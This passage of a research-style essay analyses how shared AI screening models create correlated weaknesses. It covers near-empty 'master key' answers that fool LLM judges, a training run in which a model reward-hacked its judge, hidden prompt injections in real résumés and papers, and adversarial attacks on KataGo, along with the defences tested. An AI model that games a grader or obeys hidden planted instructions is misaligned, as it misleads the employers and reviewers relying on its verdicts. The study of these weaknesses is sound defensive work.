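Suppose a weak candidate sends 20 firms the same résumé, with one untested trick that has a 5% chance of fooling any one reader, human or AI. If each firm has its own reader, the chance that the trick fools at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If all 20 firms use the same model in the same way, the chance is 5%, because the model gives the same answer each time, apart from the occasional random change. With 100 firms, the first chance rises above 99% and the second stays at 5%.

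Applying to many firms also helps honest candidates less when the firms share a model. Hedden and Raghavan cite a model of job markets by Peng and Garg in which sending more applications helps candidates under polyculture but not under monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan don't think this clearly favours polyculture, partly because wealthier people can usually send more applications. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that when the shared model underrates a good candidate, applying elsewhere protects them much less than it would if the firms' errors were independent.

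Computer security experts have already debated the risk of relying on one shared system. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report Schneier co-wrote, warned that most of the world's computers were open to the same viruses because they ran Microsoft's operating systems. Seven years later, in *Software Monoculture*, Schneier listed several flaws in that reasoning. One was that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so a company that runs two operating systems gives an intruder two ways in. He also thought experts could defend one system better than less expert staff could defend two.

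This is right when an attacker needs to succeed only once. For example, a fraudster who wants to get one malicious program into any of 20 app stores benefits from every additional reviewer with different blind spots. It applies much less to an employer whose main worry is a shortlist full of weak candidates.

The shared model's advantage is also more fragile than the gap between 64% and 5% suggests, because it depends on the candidate repeating the same trick. A candidate who sends a different trick to each of the 20 firms has a 64% chance of at least one success whether the firms share a model or not. Lohn makes a similar point about cyberattacks. When worms or networks of hijacked computers attack a target today, all the attempts typically succeed or all fail because they are copies of each other, but AI could make each attempt different. The formula for the chance that at least one of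 N independent attempts gets past n independent defences is:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

Here p is the chance that any one defence fails. With one defence, this gives the 92% for 50 tricks and the 64% for 20. Adding a second defence that the same trick must also beat cuts the 92% to 12%, which is why combining the verdicts of different models is attractive. This works only if the second defence is independent of the first.

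A candidate who tries a variety of tricks and finds one that fools the shared model can use it at every firm that uses the model, and can also sell it. If the firms relied on independent readers instead, one success would get the candidate one job offer, and the trick would probably fail at the next firm.

### Weaknesses that people share

The calculations so far assume that human readers are independent, but they aren't. They often have similar educations and the same training. Many interviewers favour attractive candidates or familiar accents, and con artists have reused a few basic frauds for generations. The bail research described earlier found that judges tend to give too much weight to the current charge. Defendants can't exploit that bias because they can't choose the charge, but some other shared biases are easy to exploit.

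Phishing emails, which try to get people to click on a harmful link, allow a rough estimate of how strongly such weaknesses are correlated. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing at a large healthcare organisation. Its 19,789 employees got one fake email a month, drawn from a set of ten. The least effective email, about an Outlook password, fooled 1.8% of recipients, while the most effective, about a change in vacation policy, fooled 30.8%.

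Each email went to thousands of people, so if employees' mistakes were independent and every email had the same underlying chance of success, the ten failure rates would mostly differ by well under one percentage point. The actual spread shows that some emails appeal to a weakness many people share. Dividing the variance of the ten rates by p(1 − p), where p is their average of 12.6%, gives an r between 0.08 and 0.09 for two employees who receive the same email.

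That matters a lot to someone who can choose the email, even though it sounds small. In slides about the study, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, Dameff (2025) writes, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" The most effective of the ten emails fooled 31% of employees. If the employees had been independent, it would have fooled about 13%, hardly more than the average. A shared model with the same average weakness would have a 74% chance of falling for at least one of ten unrelated tricks, and would then fall for it every time. So the employees were much easier to exploit than independent readers would be, but much harder to exploit than a shared model would be.

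The estimate of r depends on these ten emails as much as on these employees, and a set of more similar emails would have given a lower estimate. Clicking on a link in a busy inbox also differs from scoring a résumé against written criteria. A careful reader may be harder to fool, but readers who learned the same criteria may share more blind spots.

The table below shows how r affects the invented example. In the middle two rows, the share of cases a trick fools is assumed to vary from trick to trick according to a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions.

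| Correlation r | Standard deviation of cases fooled by one untested trick (of 200) | Cases fooled by the best of 50 tricks (of 200, approximate) | Chance that one untested trick fools at least 1 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent readers) | 3 | 17 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 60 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 31 | 150 | 17% |
| 1 (one model, same answer every time) | 44 | 185 | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.1, close to the phishing figure, the best of 50 tricks fools about 60 readers instead of 17, so the shared model's disadvantage shrinks from elevenfold to threefold. The human readers also become less vulnerable to someone who needs to fool only one of them, because a trick that fails with the first few readers is more likely to fail with the rest.

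People's mistakes are also harder to correct. Ho and colleagues found that employees who received anti-phishing training failed phishing tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received none. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked on at least one phishing link, up from about 10% after the first month. An employer that finds a flaw in a shared model can change the model or its instructions once for every case, which is an advantage over retraining 200 readers.

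The table's other extreme, a correlation of exactly 1 for a shared model, is also too simple. A trick may work on a borderline résumé and fail on a hopeless one, and organisations that use the same model give it different instructions. In *Software Monoculture*, Schneier gives the example of the Storm worm, which infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims because computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. Even so, a correlation of 0.5 would let the best of 50 tricks fool about 150 of the 200 cases.

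Correlation can also rise among models that look different. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures this by finding the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a given share of a group of models. In the invented example, it would take about 37 randomly chosen tricks to fool 85% of the independent readers at least once, but a single working trick fools every copy of one model.

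In one experiment, researchers took 20 varied programs that recognise handwritten digits and trained them all on labels from the same teacher model. Afterwards, far fewer distinct attacks were needed to break 85% of the group, although each program was about as hard to break individually as before. In the variance formula, r had gone up while p had hardly changed, so an organisation that tested each program separately would not have noticed that the group had become easier to attack.

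## Experiments that fooled AI judges with the same trick on every input

The success rates in the résumé example are invented, but researchers have measured real ones by giving AI judges the same worthless text as the answer to a wide range of questions. Some judges accepted it nearly every time, while others accepted it only for some types of question. Tricks tuned to one judge often had little effect on another.

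### Near-empty answers that judges marked correct

The clearest case was found by accident. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that was trained to solve problems by trial and error. An AI judge called Qwen2.5-72B compared each of the model's answers with a correct reference answer and returned a yes or a no, and the training reinforced whatever earned a yes. The training collapsed when the model's answers shrank to stock openings of fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking them correct.

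The model found the exploit, though nobody had set out to attack the judge, because it made many attempts and got a verdict on each. An attacker needs only those two things to search for an exploit.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such answers, which they call "master keys". Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were stock opening phrases, three in English and one each in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers submitted each one as the answer to questions from five benchmarks, two with general questions and three with mathematics problems ranging from simple arithmetic to olympiad level. None of the ten contains a solution, so a judge was wrong whenever it marked one as correct.

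| Judge | One stock opening, on factual and commonsense questions | Average of all ten answers on all five benchmarks | Highest rate for any answer on any benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73% | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 13% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 12% | 58% |
| OpenAI o1 | 3% | 6% | 37% |

Claude 4's 0.5% rate applies to only one phrase on one benchmark. On MATH, a set of high-school mathematics problems, Claude 4 accepted a blank space 58% of the time. GPT-4o accepted the stock opening on 29% of the factual questions but only 1.5% of the olympiad-level problems. A buyer who tried only one trick on one kind of question could easily choose the wrong judge.

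A universal exploit has to work on nearly every case. Some answers came close on particular benchmarks. LLaMA3-70B accepted a blank space on 95% of the olympiad-level problems, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted the stock opening on 91% of the simple arithmetic problems. No answer worked against GPT-4o, Claude 4 or o1 on more than 58% of the questions in any benchmark.

The method used earlier for phishing emails gives a rough estimate of how uniform these failures are. On MATH, Claude 4's acceptance rates for the ten answers average 26%, and dividing their variance by p(1 − p) gives an r of about 0.2. If Claude 4 accepted one of the ten answers on one MATH problem, it therefore had about a 41% chance of accepting the same answer on another. For GPT-4o on the factual questions, r is about 0.11, not far above the phishing figure of 0.08 to 0.09. Both values are far below the r of 1 in the invented example.

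This offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can use the best of the ten answers. That answer fooled Claude 4 on 58% of the MATH problems, more than twice the average. LLaMA3-70B also has a low r on the factual questions, about 0.09, but only because p is so high. Most of the ten answers fooled it most of the time, so an attacker hardly needs to search for one that works.

### Why ordinary checks missed the flaw

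No human marker would accept a colon as the solution to an equation, so the shared model has a weakness that the 200 readers did not have. A normal accuracy test would not have revealed it. On real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human markers almost as well as GPT-4o did, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An employer comparing these scores would have seen hardly any difference between the models, although one accepted the near-empty answers more than four times as often as the other.

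Larger models were not safer either. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the smallest model had the lowest acceptance rate, but it was useless as a judge. The rate was much higher in slightly larger models, lower in mid-sized ones, and higher again in the two largest.

Zhao and colleagues also tested judges with the question removed from their instructions, leaving only the submitted answer and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on simple arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on MATH. Perhaps a large model that sees the question solves the problem itself, gets the same answer as the reference, and outputs "yes" regardless of the submission. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. On one of the general benchmarks, removing the question reduced the rate only from 62% to 50%. Removing the question also has limited use outside mathematics, because a judge can't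 assess a résumé without knowing what the job is.

Asking the same judge several times did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues had two Qwen judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts from each. The larger judge's average acceptance rate fell from 67% to 51%, but the smaller one's rose from 13% to 40%. On simple arithmetic, the smaller judge's rate rose from 13% to 88%. They introduced the reasoning and the voting together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

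Voting is a poor defence because it makes a judge's more likely verdict even more likely. If a judge accepts a worthless answer 90% of the time, independently at each attempt, the majority of five verdicts accepts it 99% of the time. If the judge accepts it 10% of the time, the majority accepts it about 1% of the time. Voting therefore removes occasion noise but leaves the exploit in place or strengthens it.

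### One round of training fixed it

To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 counterexamples to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. Each counterexample was only the first sentence of a solution, labelled as wrong. The counterexamples included none of the ten test answers. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The new judge accepted the ten answers 0.1% of the time on average and at most 2.9% on any benchmark. It was no worse at ordinary judging, with a score of 0.90 for agreement with humans.

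Most of the improvement came from ordinary grading practice rather than from the counterexamples. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the near-empty answers before any of this training, and a version trained on the 160,000 graded answers alone accepted 1.1%. The smaller model improved even though the grades in that practice set came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepted 67% of the near-empty answers.

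The counterexamples helped most where weaknesses remained. On one general benchmark, they cut acceptance of a blank space from 11.5% to 0.1%, even though every counterexample was a sentence. The fix applied as widely as the flaw, since one round of training improved the verdicts on all five benchmarks. Anti-phishing training helped the employees in Ho and colleagues' study far less.

But ten fixed answers are an easy test for a repaired judge, because a real attacker would go looking for an eleventh.

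### Whether an exploit works on other judges

The stock openings first appeared in a training run with a Qwen judge. LLaMA3-70B, a model from a different company, accepted them about as readily, but o1 rejected most of them. Results from other studies conflict on whether such exploits usually transfer between models.

Two older results suggested that transfer was easy. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) used a small model to find a phrase that would raise the score of any text it was added to, then tried it on larger judges, including ChatGPT. The phrase was a threat when judges scored one text at a time, but had at most a mild effect when they compared two texts. The other result is that "null models", which give the same reply to every question, achieved high win rates on automatic tests of chatbots, according to *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues,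 2026).

Yang and colleagues' own experiment suggests the opposite. They started with decent answers to benchmark questions and had a program edit them to appeal more to a particular judge. The program could choose from eight kinds of edit, such as padding the text, making it more cheerful or adding an emoji. It ran for 25 rounds on each answer, using the judge's new score after each edit to decide what to try next. Over 65% of attempts raised the score, typically by one or two points on a nine-point scale.

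One of the edits adds an invented book citation, which is hard to call a change of style. Any increase in score also counts as a success, and the program keeps the best of its 25 results, so some of the gains may be luck. Luck can't explain all of them, though. On factual questions in one benchmark, the program raised the score by at least a full point in 96% of cases, while repeatedly rewriting the answer for clarity did so in 78%. Choosing among the eight edits at random did almost as well as the learned strategy, at 95%, so most of the advantage came from having a varied list of edits and seeing the judge's scores.

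All five judges tended to give higher scores to longer answers and italics, but their other biases differed and sometimes conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model gave higher scores to text with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave lower ones. Answers that had succeeded with one judge had low success rates when Yang and colleagues tested them on the others.

Answers tuned to the Qwen3 model worked comparatively well on other judges, but answers tuned to other judges rarely worked on it. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest to fool with answers tuned to another judge. Yang and colleagues suspect that preferences spread between models because developers trained some models on text written by other models. They did not test this, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge learned from another model's grades without picking up that model's main weakness.

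Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, report much higher transfer. They used prompt injection on five judges and counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. Between 50.5% and 62.6% of the attacks that succeeded on one open model also succeeded on another. (Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives the same top figure, which is not a new result.)

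### Why the transfer results differ

Yang and colleagues found less transfer even though they counted any increase in score as a success, which is easier to achieve than a two-point change. The difference in success criteria therefore can't explain the gap.

The type of exploit probably matters most. Developers train every general-purpose language model to follow instructions, so a planted instruction exploits something the models have in common, while a bias toward special characters is more of an accident of one model's training. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, a plain instruction with no tuning worked 58% to 67% of the time on the three open models and about 30% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The transferred attacks did about as well as the plain instruction did on the open models, which suggests that those models were all vulnerable to the same simple trick.

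Searching for the best edit on one judge also makes transfer look worse. Suppose that edits change a judge's score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of half a point. Part of each edit's effect is common to all judges and the rest is peculiar to one. If the common part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, then:

expected gain on another judge = ρ × expected gain on the judge used for the search

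The best of 25 edits is usually about two standard deviations above average, so it gains about one point on the judge used for the search. If ρ is 0.2, it gains only about 0.2 points on another judge, because the search picked it partly for quirks of the first judge that don't affect the other's score. A longer search raises the gain on both judges but leaves the ratio the same.

The choice of models also matters. Two of Maloyan and Namiot's three open models were versions of Google's Gemma 3. Versions of the same model probably share more weaknesses than the models in Yang and colleagues' study, which came from five different developers.

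An exploit can also be designed to work on some AI judges and not others. Maloyan and Namiot describe a contest on the data science site Kaggle in which entrants wrote short essays to make several AI judges disagree as much as possible, so an exploit that affected every judge equally would have lost. The winning entry combined a string of rare words with a planted instruction.

A larger comparison, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 attacks on four AI judges of machine translation. The most effective attack on every judge was a fixed template that combined several styles of planted instruction. Attacks that searched for text that worked on one model carried over poorly to the others.

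Switching to another supplier's model would therefore give the employer with 50,000 applications some protection against résumés polished for the old one, but much less against planted instructions. These are easier to counter in other ways, such as marking the résumé as evidence only, as Roy and colleagues did.

### The same model with different instructions

An exploit can also fail to carry over between two organisations that use the same model but give it different instructions. Li and colleagues had AI judges compare a good translation with a poor one that contained a planted text, and repeated the test with different standard instructions. Mistral-7B, a small model, failed to choose the good translation 37.5% of the time with the simplest instructions and 96% of the time with a more detailed set. Llama-3.1-8B failed 7% of the time with the simplest instructions, 0% with the more detailed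 set, and 73% with a third set that Google had published.

No set of instructions was safest for every model. Li and colleagues then searched for better ones, using one judge, one attack and translations from Chinese to English. The instructions they found cut Mistral-7B's failure rate from 96% to 14% and also helped against other attacks. But on the other language pairs, the average failure rate of OpenChat-3.5, the judge used in the search, rose from 2% with the detailed instructions to 6% with the new ones.

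### Newer judges and a commercial service

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On average, seven attacks succeeded 83% of the time on GPT-5 and 92% of the time on gpt-oss-120B. These rates overstate the problem, because the measure subtracts any change in an answer's quality from the change in its score and counts every positive result as a success. An attack therefore counts as successful if the planted text makes an answer slightly worse and the score stays the same.

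After adjustment for quality, the shift averaged about 1.2 points out of 10 for GPT-5 and 2.6 for gpt-oss-120B. One simple type of instruction, which told the judge to disregard its task, shifted gpt-oss-120B's scores by 8.6 points, even though that model can reason before answering.

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to April 2026 for *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* and selected only 45 relevant studies. Every judge in the experiments above came out in 2025 or earlier, so current models may well reject a blank space or a colon. Planted instructions still nearly always worked on the unprotected systems Roy and colleagues tested, including newer models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

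Commercial services can add their own protections around a model. Li and colleagues tried to raise the score of a flawed answer on PAI-Judge, a judging service from Alibaba Cloud. Five fixed attacks and one search-based attack, all prepared elsewhere, barely changed the score, but these did not include the combined template that had worked best on other judges. The researchers then tuned the answer using the service's own scores and still got no stable gain.

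When the researchers padded the tuned answer with irrelevant text, the service's overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10 depending on the amount of padding, although the errors in the answer stayed the same. Scores from the service's "Plus" version varied between about 1 and 8. This was a single test case, and the padding lowered some scores and raised others, so it is better evidence that the scores are unstable than that an attacker can reliably control them. But an attacker can submit whichever version scores highest. The service's resistance to attacks developed on other models was poor evidence that it would resist one developed on the service itself.

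### KataGo: a superhuman player with a learnable weakness

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained another program purely to beat KataGo. This attacker loses to amateurs, but it learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured before KataGo detected the danger.

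The attacker won 97.3% of its games against a version of KataGo playing at superhuman strength, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the pattern and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The pattern is a universal exploit because it wins nearly every game against a given program. Even programs that play exceptionally well in ordinary games can be vulnerable to it.

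KataGo's developer began adding examples of the ring pattern to the program's training in December 2022, and by May 2023 this seemed to have worked. According to the *Adversarial policies in Go* site, the new version beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games, even when it chose moves without looking ahead.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against this type of repair and two others. In the table, "visits" measures how much the defending program searches before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

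| Repaired program | Games won by a new attacker | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples of the ring pattern | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more examples | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| New program with a different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, differing in size and shape in ways a human would find unimportant. A new one, which Tseng and colleagues call the "gift attack", got the December 2023 version of KataGo to let its opponent capture two stones for no good reason, which lost it the game. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

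The repairs helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the first row fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, another new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. But the new attackers needed much less computing than training the programs they beat, in one case less than 5%.

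KataGo also helps explain the conflicting results on transfer. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the program with the different type of network, but it won 78% after further training against that program. The program had the same underlying weakness, even though the exact moves rarely worked on it. A low transfer rate between two AI judges could likewise mean only that the attacker has to adjust the trick.

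Tseng and colleagues' attackers could consult a copy of the defending Go program as often as they liked, and one needed about 500 days of processor time to win 60% of its games at a fairly low level of search. A job applicant who gets one rejection email per attempt has nothing comparable, though a résumé service that buys access to the employer's model comes closer.

Repeated attack and repair has also had mixed success with AI judges. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes judges that grade each task against written criteria. An attacking model looked for answers that would outscore an honest one, and a repair step then rewrote the criteria. On 2,796 tasks where the attacker had succeeded, the honest answer came first 0.1% of the time before the repair and 33% afterwards. Further rounds of attack and repair raised the system's overall accuracy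 from 0.506 to 0.533.

So the honest answer still scored lower on two-thirds of those tasks after the first repair, while Zhao and colleagues needed only one round to almost eliminate the flaw they studied. The near-empty answers were probably easier to fix because they all had the same obvious fault, which a judge could learn to recognise from one type of counterexample. When criteria are written separately for each task, each set can have a different loophole.

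## Manipulated résumés and papers in real use

Some job applicants and researchers try to manipulate the models that read their résumés and papers, mostly with much simpler methods than those used to attack KataGo and the AI judges. There is now decent evidence of how often applicants do this, but almost none of how often it gets them hired.

### Hidden text in real résumés

A PDF can contain text that a person can't see, such as white letters on a white background or letters one point high. Software that extracts text from the file still passes this hidden text to the model along with everything else.

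Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for such text in 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company that collaborated on the study. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

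Their main detector first uses simple rules to flag text that is smaller than four points, is nearly the same colour as its background, or leaves almost no visible mark when the page is displayed. A language model then reads only the flagged passages and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, such as a watermark left by a file converter. To check this detector, the researchers built a second one that compares a picture of each page with the extracted text. They ran both on 62,029 résumés and inspected samples by hand.

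| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Inspected by hand | Actually manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Across all the résumés, the main detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%. About 14% of the flags were false alarms, and removing them lowers the share to 0.9%, so 1% isn't quite the "conservative lower bound" that Zhang and colleagues call it. The true share could also be a few times higher. A sample of 100 résumés that the detectors had passed turned up no manipulation, but that result is compatible with the detectors missing up to 3% of the résumés they passed. This would be about 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as the two detectors correctly caught.

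More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid lists of skills, descriptions of experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement, but no commands. Only about 140 of the nearly 200,000 résumés contained a command, ranging from "Hire Me" to longer instructions to ignore the model's task and recommend the candidate. At these rates, the employer with 50,000 applications would receive about 500 with hidden text, including about 35 with hidden commands.

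Applicants were hiding skills in their résumés before employers used language models to screen them. In the applicant-tracking data, the share of flagged résumés was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when the likely target was software that matched keywords. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the other dataset, the share fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025, but the number of manipulated résumés kept growing because the number of applications grew.

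Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall. Applicants may also have switched to tricks in visible text, which neither detector looks for. The study also found that none of the hidden commands looked like the product of an automated search, but the detectors would have missed a résumé tuned with visible phrases.

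The employer's 200 human readers would never have seen white text, so this exploit works only because a machine reads the file. Some of these candidates may have had the skills they listed in white text, in which case the hidden text could have made the software's rating more accurate. Even then, the human readers would have seen a different document from the one the software processed.

The main detector of manipulated résumés costs only about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, or $5 for all 50,000 applications. General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly on a test set of 10,000 résumés. Two caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated ones, and a third caught 87% but flagged nearly every résumé. They did badly because they look for suspicious wording, and a hidden list of programming languages is worded like an ordinary one.

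### One added sentence in a pool of ten

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) used invented résumés to test whether hidden text works. They asked a model to rank ten candidates for an IT support job, then added one sentence to one résumé and asked again. The sentence either described the candidate as exceptionally well qualified or told the model to rate the candidate above all the others, whatever the résumé contained.

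In some pools, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In others, half had five years and half had ten. The table gives the share of rounds in which the résumé rose, with the average number of places gained in brackets.

| Résumé with the added sentence | Model | Description | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86% (4.2) | 85% (4.1) |
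| One of ten equal candidates | GPT-4o-mini | 7% (0.6) | 60% (2.4) |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% (3.0) | 93% (6.5) |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 7% (0.0) | 46% (2.6) |
| Stronger candidate in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59% (1.5) | 79% (2.0) |
| Stronger candidate in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 14% (0.1) | 49% (1.0) |

With equal candidates, DeepSeek-V3.2's results were close to the worst possible. The sentence succeeded 86% of the time, and the maximum was 90% because one résumé in ten starts in first place and can't rise. It raised candidates by an average of 4.2 places, and the maximum was 4.5 because the average starting place is 5.5. The candidate therefore usually ended up in first or second place.

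With DeepSeek-V3.2 and the command, a candidate with half the experience typically finished ahead of nearly all the stronger ones. Baxi and colleagues understate this result when they conclude that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. If the model ranks all five stronger candidates first, the weaker ones hold places 6 to 10 and average place 8. That is their worst possible average, so a gain of 6.5 places puts them at 1.5 or better.

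The description had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, but the command had much more. Even so, the command worked for weaker candidates only about half as often with GPT-4o-mini as with DeepSeek-V3.2, so the same sentence helps an applicant much more at some firms than at others.

The experiment used one job, one résumé template and one set of instructions to the model, so even the 93% result doesn't show that the command works universally. Baxi and colleagues also did not test any defences, such as the ones that worked for Roy and colleagues.

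### When other candidates use the same trick

Baxi and colleagues also added the sentence to several résumés in the same pool. The advantage shrank as more candidates had it, an effect they call saturation. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, the success rate was close to zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained the sentence. Only one candidate can hold each place in a ranking, so candidates who use the same trick compete with each other.

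A simple model shows how this works. Suppose N candidates are equally good, k of them use a trick, and the trick puts every user above every non-user. The users share the top k places, so their average place is (k + 1)/2. Without the trick it would have been (N + 1)/2. The difference is:

average gain per user = (N − k)/2

In a pool of ten, a single user gains 4.5 places, close to the 4.2 that Baxi and colleagues measured. Five users gain 2.5 places each, and ten users gain nothing. These gains come entirely from the non-users, who each drop k/2 places when there are k users.

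In this model, applicants still have a reason to use a trick when everyone else does, even though they then place no better on average than if nobody used it. If nine of the ten candidates already use it, the last honest one comes tenth. Using the trick raises that candidate to an average place of 5.5, the same 4.5-place gain that the first user got. With N candidates, the benefit of using the trick is always (N − 1)/2 places, however many others use it.

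The real model may be less exploitable than the formula implies. Under the formula, when eight of the ten candidates add the sentence, they should still rise one place on average, but in the experiment hardly any of them rose. Perhaps DeepSeek-V3.2 gives the sentence less weight when it appears in most of the résumés. If so, the pressure on other candidates to add it would also fade as its use spread. Baxi and colleagues attribute the collapse to competition and did not measure what happened to the candidates without the sentence, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

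Hidden text helps an applicant most when few competitors use it, and few real applicants currently do. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, an applicant who hides text has about a 91% chance of being the only one in a pool of ten to do so. For hidden commands, which are rarer, the chance is above 99%.

Pass-or-fail decisions don't saturate in this way. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, a trick that adds ten points gets an interview for every candidate who uses it and would otherwise have scored between 60 and 69, no matter how many others use it. No honest candidate loses a place at this stage, but the employer has to interview more weak candidates.

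That lasts only while the employer can afford the extra interviews. If it raises the pass mark to 80 to reduce the number, users of the trick have about the same chance of an interview as before, and honest candidates with scores in the 70s lose theirs. The trick can therefore cost the employer money or, if the number of interview places is fixed, take interviews away from honest applicants.

### Did hidden text change who got hired?

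These two studies do not show whether manipulating a résumé changes who is shortlisted or hired in real use. The résumés from hireEZ came with no record of these outcomes, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately did not test the hidden text on live screening systems. Baxi and colleagues measured ranking positions and did not model shortlists, interviews or later human checks.

Multiplying the two results would be a mistake because most real applicants hid skills, while the experiment tested praise and commands. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as education and skills. Zhang and colleagues think "Hire Me" probably gets lost at that step, while a hidden skill goes into the field that the software scores. If that is right, the common form of hidden text works better than the form researchers usually study, but no field data confirm it.

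A company like hireEZ could score each flagged résumé twice, once as submitted and once with the hidden text removed, and count how many pass the cut-off only with the hidden text. This would show how many places on shortlists were at stake, without affecting any applicant. It would not show who was eventually hired, because a candidate who gets an interview through a trick may well fail it.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

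Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review each paper before accepting it. Many forbid reviewers to use language models, but some reviewers use them anyway. Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (July 2025) reported that 17 papers on the preprint site arXiv contained hidden prompts asking AI tools for good reviews. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The Japan Times added that most of the papers were in computer science and that the authors had hidden the prompts with white text or extremely small fonts.

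*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 papers containing hidden prompts. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave the model an outline of the review it should write, with four great strengths and a few weaknesses that would be easy to fix. Seven of the 18 used exactly the same two sentences, which suggests that authors were copying the trick from one another instead of each having to find an exploit.

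One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. But all 18 papers asked for praise, and Lin points out that a real trap would ask for something that doesn't help the author, such as a review of a different paper.

The count is also a minimum, because authors can hide a prompt in the version they submit and delete it before they publish. Outsiders find only the prompts that authors left in.

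The prompts found in 2025 probably had little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one of them. The model did not follow the instruction to leave out negatives, and it rated the paper very highly even without the prompt. Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when the person using the model explicitly asked for criticism. Better-designed prompts can have large effects, though. *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) describes a simulation in *JAMA Network Open* in which, under some conditions, recommendations to accept rose from none to nearly all.

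A hidden prompt also works only if a model reads it. Under ordinary peer review, several people judge each paper, and the prompt can affect only the reviews of those who paste the file into a chatbot. The employer gives up this accidental protection when it replaces its 200 readers. Some conferences are giving up part of it too. Lin reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, now adds an AI-written review to every paper, so at least one model will read any hidden prompt. But these reviews contain no scores, and people still make the decisions, so a prompt that manipulates the AI review has less effect on whether the paper is accepted.

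### How conferences responded

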